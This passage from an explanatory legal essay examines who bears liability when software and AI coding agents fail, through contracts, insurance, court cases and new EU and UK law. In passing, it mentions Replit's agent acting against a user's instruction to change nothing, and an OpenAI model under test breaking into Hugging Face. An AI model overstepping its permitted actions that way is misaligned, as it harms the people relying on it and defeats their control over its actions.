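Cursor goes further and offers an agent that approves changes. The customer sets a maximum level of risk, and the agent rates each pull request and can approve those below the limit. Under clause 1.4, the customer is still responsible for evaluating the code, since people can delegate a task and remain answerable for it. However, the documented record of the agent's approval looks like the record of a person's, so the evidence may not show whether the agent or a person assisted by AI approved a faulty change. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a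 similar option for Copilot, which is off unless an administrator enables it.

### Who signs, and who takes the blame

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, allow AI-written code but require a person to vouch for it. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human can add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, a proposed change to the code. The line certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The submitter must also review everything the AI wrote and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The policy shipped with version 7.0 of the kernel, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

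Contributors also have to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line, which originally named the tool and the model version. A July patch, *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026), shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). This saves contributors some trouble, but if one model later turns out to make a characteristic mistake, the line won't help anyone find other patches written with that model.

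The patch itself illustrates the kernel's method. Brauner signed it as its author, three reviewers added their names, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, also signed it. Each chose to put their name to a particular role. These lines don't prove that the reviewers read the patch carefully, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to pay for damage, since the kernel's licence disclaims liability. In practice, "full responsibility" means explaining the code, fixing it and risking the maintainers' trust. The project behind the Rust programming language is stricter and bans "vibecoded" contributions, as Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding*. In vibe coding, a person describes what they want and judges the result by running it, without reading the code.

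Companies seem to place responsibility much higher up. CloudBees' *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a survey of 213 technology leaders at large companies, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Asked who is ultimately accountable for AI-related failures, 46 percent named the chief technology officer or the vice-president of engineering. Only 7 percent named the engineer who shipped the change, according to CloudBees' *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026). In the same survey, 93 percent had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56 percent always enforced it.

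CloudBees sells software that tracks who approved each release, so it benefits if executives worry about this. The 46 percent is the largest group but not a majority. Another vendor, Aikido, got a different result in its *State of AI, Developers, & Security* (2026), a survey of 450 security leaders and engineers. There, 53 percent would hold the security team accountable, though respondents could choose more than one answer. Both surveys measure opinions about who should be held accountable, and they don't show that any executive lost a bonus or a job.

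Still, both practices make sense. The kernel's rule gives the submitter a reason to read the code before it is merged, when reading it can still prevent harm. An executive rarely sees the change but decides how many reviewers a team has, how quickly it must ship and whether anyone may skip the process. A company can therefore expect the engineer to explain a bad change and the executive to correct the conditions that let it through.

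### Negotiating the risk, and insuring it

Large customers can negotiate a vendor's standard terms, and they have more room to do so when they hire a supplier to build software than when they subscribe to a tool. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how the two sides argue. The customer argues that a security hole introduced by an AI is no different from one introduced by a human engineer, because the supplier chose to use AI and is best placed to test the result. The supplier replies that AI output is unpredictable and depends on what the customer provides, and that unlimited liability is out of proportion to the fee.

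The firm recommends placing each risk with whoever controls it. The supplier would be responsible for a security hole in the code as delivered and tested. The customer would be responsible if it changed the code without retesting it, or deployed it in an environment where it hadn't been tested. For ordinary defects, the supplier would first repair or redo the work, and a general cap would limit any compensation. Higher caps could apply to copyright infringement, breaches of confidentiality and data protection, so even negotiated contracts would still favor copyright claims over claims for defects.

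Morgan Lewis would also release the supplier from liability when the loss results from the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review. If the shop had signed such a contract and its reviewer had approved the deletion script without reading it, the supplier could argue that the required review never took place and that the shop should bear the loss. The shop would have to rely on its records, which show that he approved the script but not that he read it.

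The customer has to absorb or insure any losses the supplier doesn't cover, and insurers have begun to limit their own exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. These policies mainly cover injury and physical damage to other people's property, so even without the exclusion, one probably wouldn't have covered the shop's deleted orders. The shop would need cyber or professional liability insurance, and would have to check whether that policy also has an AI exclusion.

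## Whom have courts blamed when software failed?

If neither the vendor nor an insurer covers the lost orders, the shop's remaining option is to sue. Judges have little experience with coding agents, but they have dealt with faulty software for decades. They have blamed different parties for it, including hundreds of innocent people in one British scandal.

### Why buyers usually recover only under contract

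A business that buys faulty software can sue the supplier for breach of contract, but the contract may promise little and cap the supplier's liability. The business would often rather sue for negligence, because a supplier can owe a duty of care regardless of what it promised. The pure economic loss rule usually prevents this, because it generally bars negligence claims for financial loss unless the loss follows from injury to a person or damage to property.

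In Spartan Steel v Martin, a well-known English case of 1973, a contractor digging up a road carelessly cut the cable that powered a metal factory. The power cut spoiled a batch of metal in the furnace. The metal lost £368 of its value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that batch. It would also have made £1,767 from four more batches while the power was off. The Court of Appeal awarded £768 for the spoiled batch and nothing for the other four, although the contractor's carelessness had foreseeably caused both losses.

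One justification for the rule is that financial losses spread almost without limit. When a faulty update grounds an airline, hotels, taxi drivers and the passengers' employers lose money too, and no supplier could insure against claims from all of them. Another is that a business buyer can bargain and pay for more protection, so a court that let it sue in negligence would be giving it that protection for free. This argument is reasonable for an airline with its own lawyers but weaker for the online shop, which accepted standard terms when it opened an account.

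A claimant can get around the rule by arguing that the failure damaged property, although courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as property damage. The claimant can also rely on a duty that the law imposes on everyone regardless of contract, such as the duty not to interfere with other people's computers.

Even then, the supplier can invoke the liability cap. Many American courts refuse to enforce a cap against a customer who proves gross negligence. A buyer who agrees to a cap accepts ordinary mistakes, which every supplier makes, but hardly agrees that the supplier may stop taking care. The definition of gross negligence varies by state. Georgia's statute defines it as failing to take the care that even an inattentive person of common sense would take. New York requires conduct close to deliberate wrongdoing. In Sommer v. Federal Signal (1992), New York's highest court let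 a jury decide whether a fire-alarm company had been grossly negligent when its dispatcher ignored signals from a burning skyscraper.

English judges ask whether a liability cap in a supplier's standard terms is reasonable. English law has no general exception to such caps for gross negligence. In the 1990s the computer company ICL supplied St Albans council with software that overstated the local population by nearly 3,000. The council therefore set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000. The High Court found the limit unreasonable, partly because ICL had insurance of £50 million, and after an appeal the council kept about £685,000. A shop with an $80,000 loss and a $120 cap could make a similar argument in England.

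The economic loss rule does not protect a supplier whose software injures someone. The best-known injuries involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. Earlier models had hardware locks that stopped the beam if the machine was in the wrong position, but AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. If an operator typed the wrong treatment and corrected it within about eight seconds, the machine could fire its high-powered beam without the equipment that normally spread it. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died. In the standard investigation, published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner describe operators who saw so many cryptic error messages that they routinely pressed a key to continue. AECL at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible,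 until a physicist and an operator in Tyler, Texas, reproduced the fault by repeating the keystrokes. The lawsuits were settled, so no court ruled on who was to blame.

### Delta and CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects computers against hackers. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers an update that made Falcon look for a twenty-first piece of data where there were only twenty. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Delta said it lost $500 million. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the company's liability at less than $10 million.

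Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence, trespass, fraud, a defective product and unfair business practices. CrowdStrike asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to NBC Philadelphia, it argued that Delta was trying to escape the contract by presenting a contract dispute as something else, which Georgia's economic loss rule forbids. Delta answered that CrowdStrike had broken duties that exist independently of the contract, including those under trespass law. TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* sets out both positions.

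On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Press accounts conflict on whether she also allowed a fraud claim. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that one narrow fraud claim survived, about a promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud among the claims she dismissed, along with product liability and deceptive practices. TechRadar is probably right that the fraud claims survived in part.

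The gross negligence claim rests on how CrowdStrike released the update. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegation that the company did no "minimal testing" and did not use "staged deployments", in which a supplier sends an update to a few machines before the rest. Delta says testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. The judge also cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". The use of that admission in court may discourage other suppliers from being so frank.

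At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so her ruling was not a finding that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that she called this standard "indulgent".

The trespass claim depends on whether CrowdStrike had Delta's permission for what it did. CrowdStrike says that its contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike went beyond that permission by secretly changing how it delivered updates, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. A customer in Jason Lemkin's position might try the same argument against a coding agent's vendor, since Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing. Replit could reply that he had let the agent use the database.

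Whether Delta can recover most of its claimed losses depends on its contract with CrowdStrike, which caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes consequential damages, such as lost ticket sales. If those limits hold, even an award of $10 million would cover only 2 percent of what Delta says it lost. Proof of gross negligence could remove the limits, although Carlinsky expects Georgia law to keep damages to "single-digit millions" in any case. CrowdStrike has also sued in federal court for a declaration that it owes only what the contract provides. According to ASIS International, CrowdStrike also argues that other major airlines were operating almost normally the next day, while Delta took several more days to recover. A jury might therefore decide that Delta caused part of its own loss, even if the cap does not apply.

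The case has not reached trial. CrowdStrike told investors in *Commitments and Contingencies* that discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other, was "ongoing", and no later ruling on liability has emerged. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a class action against CrowdStrike by stranded passengers, who had no contract with the company, as Kay reports in *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. Other airlines may have recovered money privately. United's insurer maintains that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, but the insurer has an interest in making that claim because it is trying to avoid paying.

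### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Delta blamed its supplier for a computer failure, but the Post Office in Britain blamed the people who used its computers. Its Horizon system, supplied by ICL and later by ICL's parent company Fujitsu, kept the accounts of post office branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Bugs in Horizon showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

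Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the rule repealed because a prosecution might fail merely for not meeting its "technical requirements". The Law Commission, which reviews English law, recommended repealing it in 1997, and Parliament did so. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as presuming that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

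Suppose Horizon recorded that a branch should hold £30,000, but the safe held £20,000. The prosecutor could present the record without proving that Horizon worked, unless the subpostmaster produced some evidence of a malfunction. If she did, the prosecutor had to prove to the criminal standard that the record was reliable. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that in principle she didn't need much evidence. But she saw only her own screen, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. She had no way to investigate a bug in a national network, whereas the physicist at the Therac-25 hospital could repeat the fault at the machine.

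Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, but never got the full set. An engineer from Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The change in the law can't explain the whole increase, because Horizon arrived at about the same time. The Post Office's conduct also contributed to the wrongful convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew. The presumption and the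 Post Office's conduct reinforced each other, because hiding Horizon's bugs would have helped prosecutors much less if they had had to prove that it worked.

In December 2019, in a civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters against the Post Office, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The claimants had obtained internal documents that earlier defendants never saw, but they needed outside investors to pay for the case. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. Civil claimants started from a better position than criminal defendants because, as Mayer Brown points out, civil law had never adopted the presumption when it dropped its own version of section 69.

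Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in May 2024, but it has not abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces an amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in March 2026. The amendment would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that French, German and Indian courts already demand more proof and still function. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules.

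The committee that writes those rules has moved cautiously. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. This would be a real difficulty because almost every trial now involves phone records, card payments or camera footage, but Chakrabarti's amendment largely avoided it by admitting unchallenged evidence without such proof. The committee approved draft rules for consultation with the peers who had spoken. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as a way to "encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions", so they would not remove the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which came into force in October, did not include them.

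Fujitsu has faced little legal consequence. Paul Patterson, the head of its European business, told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. When the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, Fujitsu had contributed nothing and taxpayers were funding the compensation. The police were investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. Lord Beamish said in the March 2026 debate that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position and was now opposing an appeal over Capture, an older branch accounting program that also had faults.

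### Uber's test car and the moral crumple zone

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left it identified an imminent collision, but Uber had added a one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

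Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the software failed. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and gave her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

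In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that she saw no basis for charging Uber. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez, who had been in the driver's seat, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, the only criminal punishment anyone received in the case. Uber paid compensation to members of Herzberg's family under a settlement reached within two weeks of her death.

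Madeleine Elish discusses the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its maker at the human's expense. Her older examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447. In each case, public attention settled on the people closest to the accident, who had limited control over how the system behaved.

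Vasquez fits this pattern, although she wasn't blameless. She had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and a careful driver might well have saved Herzberg. But Uber had decided that one person should watch an automated car for hours, and experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people do this well. The company also built in the delay and disabled the backup braking system. Prosecutors could use video to show where Vasquez was looking, but to convict Uber, they would have had to prove that people in the company had the mental state required for a crime when they made staffing and design decisions.

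The subpostmasters are a more extreme case of what Elish describes, in which the nearest human takes the blame. Unlike Vasquez, who had failed at part of her job, many subpostmasters had made no error, and the Post Office punished them for losses that existed only in Horizon's records. The term "crumple zone", which suggests a structure that passively takes the impact, also leaves out the Post Office's decision to prosecute, and to keep prosecuting while evidence of Horizon's faults accumulated.

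### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed but required him to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla.

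Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had taught drivers to trust the car too much, through the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public claims, and had let the system operate on roads it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

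| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | The jury's total | $129 million |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | Set separately by the jury | $200 million |
| What Tesla owes under the verdict | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |
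| What Tesla would owe with punitive damages limited to three times its share | $42.6 million + $127.7 million | $170.3 million |

Law360 reported the verdict as $329 million, the full compensation plus the punitive damages. Tesla owes less than that because Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

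Tesla's supporters are attacking the punitive damages in particular. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for this business-friendly group objects that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". That finding doesn't settle whether Tesla should pay punitive damages, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved. A company responsible for a third of a crash can still deserve punishment for knowingly taking the risk.

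The objection to the amount is stronger. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to cancel the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be $127.7 million, and the $200 million punitive award would fall by about $72 million. If it multiplies the jury's full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

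Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

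McGee still carries most of the fault, though Elish's theory might lead one to expect him to carry all of it on Tesla's behalf. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. But in February 2025 a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over another fatal crash from 2019, because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would kill or seriously injure someone (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

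### Why the outcomes differed

The type of court clearly mattered, though four disputes are too few to isolate a single cause. These four also became famous partly because they were unusual. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty. It can't divide guilt by percentage between a safety driver and her employer, and if prosecutors never charge the employer, its conduct matters only as background. The civil jury in Miami could assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. American civil courts also let claimants demand a company's internal documents, and a lawyer who expects a share of the award has a reason to spend years reading them.

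Control of evidence may have mattered even more. Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that it didn't have some of the data from the crash. Their forensic expert recovered it from the car's computer, and it became important evidence at the trial. Tesla denied hiding anything and blamed mistakes in how it had handled the data. Misra also lacked the records she needed, and she had no way to get them because they were not in her branch. The 555 claimants obtained such records only years after her trial, at enormous cost. Without this evidence, either civil case could have failed, leaving the manufacturer or the Post Office with the only authoritative account of what its system did.

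Marketing can turn an operator's misplaced trust into evidence against the company that encouraged it. McGee's expectation that the car would brake made him look careless, but it also supported the claim that Tesla had oversold Autopilot. Vasquez could not easily use this argument, because she was a trained employee with instructions to watch the road, and Uber wasn't selling her a car. But claims based on marketing alone are hard to win. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, undid a class action accusing Tesla of misleading buyers about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

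Claimants also need a defendant who can pay. Tesla could afford $243 million and a private driver almost certainly could not, so the victims had a strong reason to prove the company's share of the fault. Claims against wealthy companies can still fail, because CrowdStrike has a contract to rely on and a military contractor may have immunity. A wealthy company can also be harder to prosecute, because its lawyers can contest every document and its ability to pay damages does not help prosecutors.

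Most of these points are awkward for the shop's reviewer. His approval of the deletion script is recorded under his name, but the tool vendor, not the shop, probably holds the tests showing how often its agent misreads vague instructions. If the shop uses only its own records to decide whether to dismiss him, he may look like the sole cause of the loss. In a civil suit, the shop could also demand the vendor's tests, and the EU's new product liability rules are meant to help injured people obtain such evidence.

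## How do new liability laws treat software and AI?

A person whose toaster catches fire can usually claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Lawmakers designed this rule for physical goods, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it covered software. Under EU law, it covers software that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. English law has not changed, but in July 2026 a group of senior lawyers published a detailed account of how it applies to AI. California made a smaller change than the EU by abolishing one defence.

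The legal outcome of this invented accident depends heavily on where the victim lives. A company sells a smart controller for home water heaters. One of its engineers has a coding agent rewrite the code that regulates the temperature, a reviewer approves the change, and the company sends it to every controller as an update. The new code treats a missing sensor reading as zero degrees, so after a power cut the heater never switches off. The water scalds a woman in her shower, and treatment and lost wages cost her €60,000. A guesthouse company that bought the same controller from a wholesaler notices the fault before anyone uses the water, but it has to close for two weeks and loses €20,000 in bookings.

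### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not count information or "the mere source code of software" as a product. The directive therefore covers the program running in the heater controller but not the source code that the coding agent wrote.

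A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, including some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. A warning doesn't cure a defect, so the controller company couldn't avoid liability by having its manual warn of scalding water. A better later version doesn't prove that the earlier one was defective. The most important rule for AI is that a manufacturer that designs a product able to learn and develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer can't escape this liability by showing that the behaviour was unpredictable, although that can defeat a negligence claim.

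The scalded woman can sue the controller company. If that company is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative, and a shop that can't name anyone liable within a month is liable too. A business that puts its own brand on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own name. They will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The directive won't stop JPMorgan, for example, from leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

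Her claim against the coding agent's vendor is much less certain. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but a component has to be part of the product or connected to it. The coding agent only helped write the controller's program, like a machine tool used to make a product in a factory. She would have to argue that the agent was itself a defective product and that its defect caused her injury. If a language model built into the controller for voice commands had turned up the heat, the model's developer would much more clearly be a component manufacturer.

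Only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. They can also claim for lost data, within narrow limits. If the update had wiped the woman's family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she had a free backup. She could claim nothing for files she also used for work, although she could claim for a damaged laptop that she used for both work and personal purposes. The online shop can't claim for its deleted orders, both because it is a company and because the orders were business data. The guesthouse can't claim either, because it is a company and its lost bookings are pure economic loss, which the directive leaves to other laws.

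### Updates, evidence and defences

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new directive keeps that defence, except for software that the manufacturer still controls. The controller company supplied the faulty update, so it is liable even though the controller was safe when the woman bought it. It would also be liable if it had failed to supply an update needed for safety. If she had carelessly failed to install such an update, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, but an update that substantially changes the product can start a new ten-year period.

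She still has to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Once her claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the controller was defective. It must also presume a defect if the controller broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as a domestic shower probably does when it scalds someone. For some AI systems, the EU AI Act's rules on record-keeping and human oversight could count among those safety rules. If the injury is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

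Other failures may be too obscure for an outsider to explain. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, without explaining how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it has a reason to produce its records, whereas the presumption in the Horizon cases gave the Post Office a reason to withhold them.

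The company can defend itself by proving that a legal requirement caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The second defence, called the development risk defence, could matter for AI models, whose failures even their developers often can't explain. But it is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. The defence would not help here, because the company could have found the fault by unplugging a sensor. Member states may exclude the defence for particular categories of product if they can show that doing so is in the public interest.

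Human approval is not on the list of defences. The controller company can't escape liability by blaming its own reviewer, and blaming an outside contractor wouldn't reduce what it owes, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. In Benavides v. Tesla, the jury split responsibility between Tesla and the driver, so Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. Under the EU rule, if a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the full compensation and had to pursue the driver for his share. Contracts can't limit the victim's claim either. The controller company and the coding agent's vendor can agree on who bears the cost, so the vendor's liability cap may leave the company paying nearly everything.

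Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. Volunteers who publish a temperature library are not liable if a defect in it leads to someone being scalded, but a manufacturer that builds the library into its controller is. These rules give companies a reason to check free code before they use it and spare volunteers from liability for products they have never seen.

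Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there will have to rely on its existing law, because a directive alone doesn't give one private party a claim against another. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The 1985 rules will still govern products placed on the market before the deadline, so two people with identical controllers could have different rights for years if one bought hers in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

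### The AI liability directive that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue for negligence. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, criticised the proposal for still requiring fault and called for strict liability for general-purpose systems.

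The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, recounts. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has taken the same position, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

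The AI Act lets regulators demand information from companies and fine them, but it cannot replace a liability law because fines don't compensate anyone for medical treatment or lost bookings. The Product Liability Directive has a gap that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face made obvious. It applies to products that a company has placed on the EU market or put into service there, and a model still under test may not have been either. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive in any case, because it is a company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law that would cover testing and development.

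The withdrawn proposal might have helped the guesthouse prove its case, but compensation for lost bookings would still have depended on national law. French courts can compensate purely financial loss if someone's fault directly caused it, while the general negligence rule in German law mostly excludes such loss.

### What English lawyers think the courts would do

The legal statement by Lavy and colleagues comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It describes existing law, proposes no reform and doesn't bind any court, but it may still influence judges. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the work, points out that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

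If the parties have a contract, it settles most liability questions; otherwise, the main route is a negligence claim. According to Whittaker's summary, a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will a developer who builds an application for one narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it couldn't foresee. These are predictions, since nobody seems to have applied negligence law to an AI failure yet, according to the statement quoted in the Law Gazette.

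Proving causation could be difficult if an AI system's own choices come between the developer's carelessness and the harm. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, warned during the consultation that victims would have no remedy if a court treated a system's self-learning as a break in the chain of causation. The final statement compares the situation to that of an adult who leaves a child with matches, who can be liable for the fire even if the child lit it deliberately. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that the drafters think an AI system's limited autonomy should likewise not normally break the chain.

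A victim may also be unable to prove which of several parties caused the harm. The fault in the heater's code might come from the model, from the way the vendor built the agent or from the engineer's instructions. English courts faced this problem when people who had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers couldn't show which exposure made them ill. The courts allowed claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk, but they have kept this exception narrow, and it helps only against defendants who were careless.

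The standard of care for professionals is what competent members of their profession would do. A professional can be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to check its output, or not using AI when competent colleagues would have. In software, if most competent engineers come to approve an agent's changes after a quick look, a reviewer who does the same can argue that he met the standard. English judges can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, but they seldom do.

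A professional also needs evidence that they exercised judgment. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises doctors to record why they used an AI tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a note would be much stronger evidence of judgment than GitHub's approval records for code.

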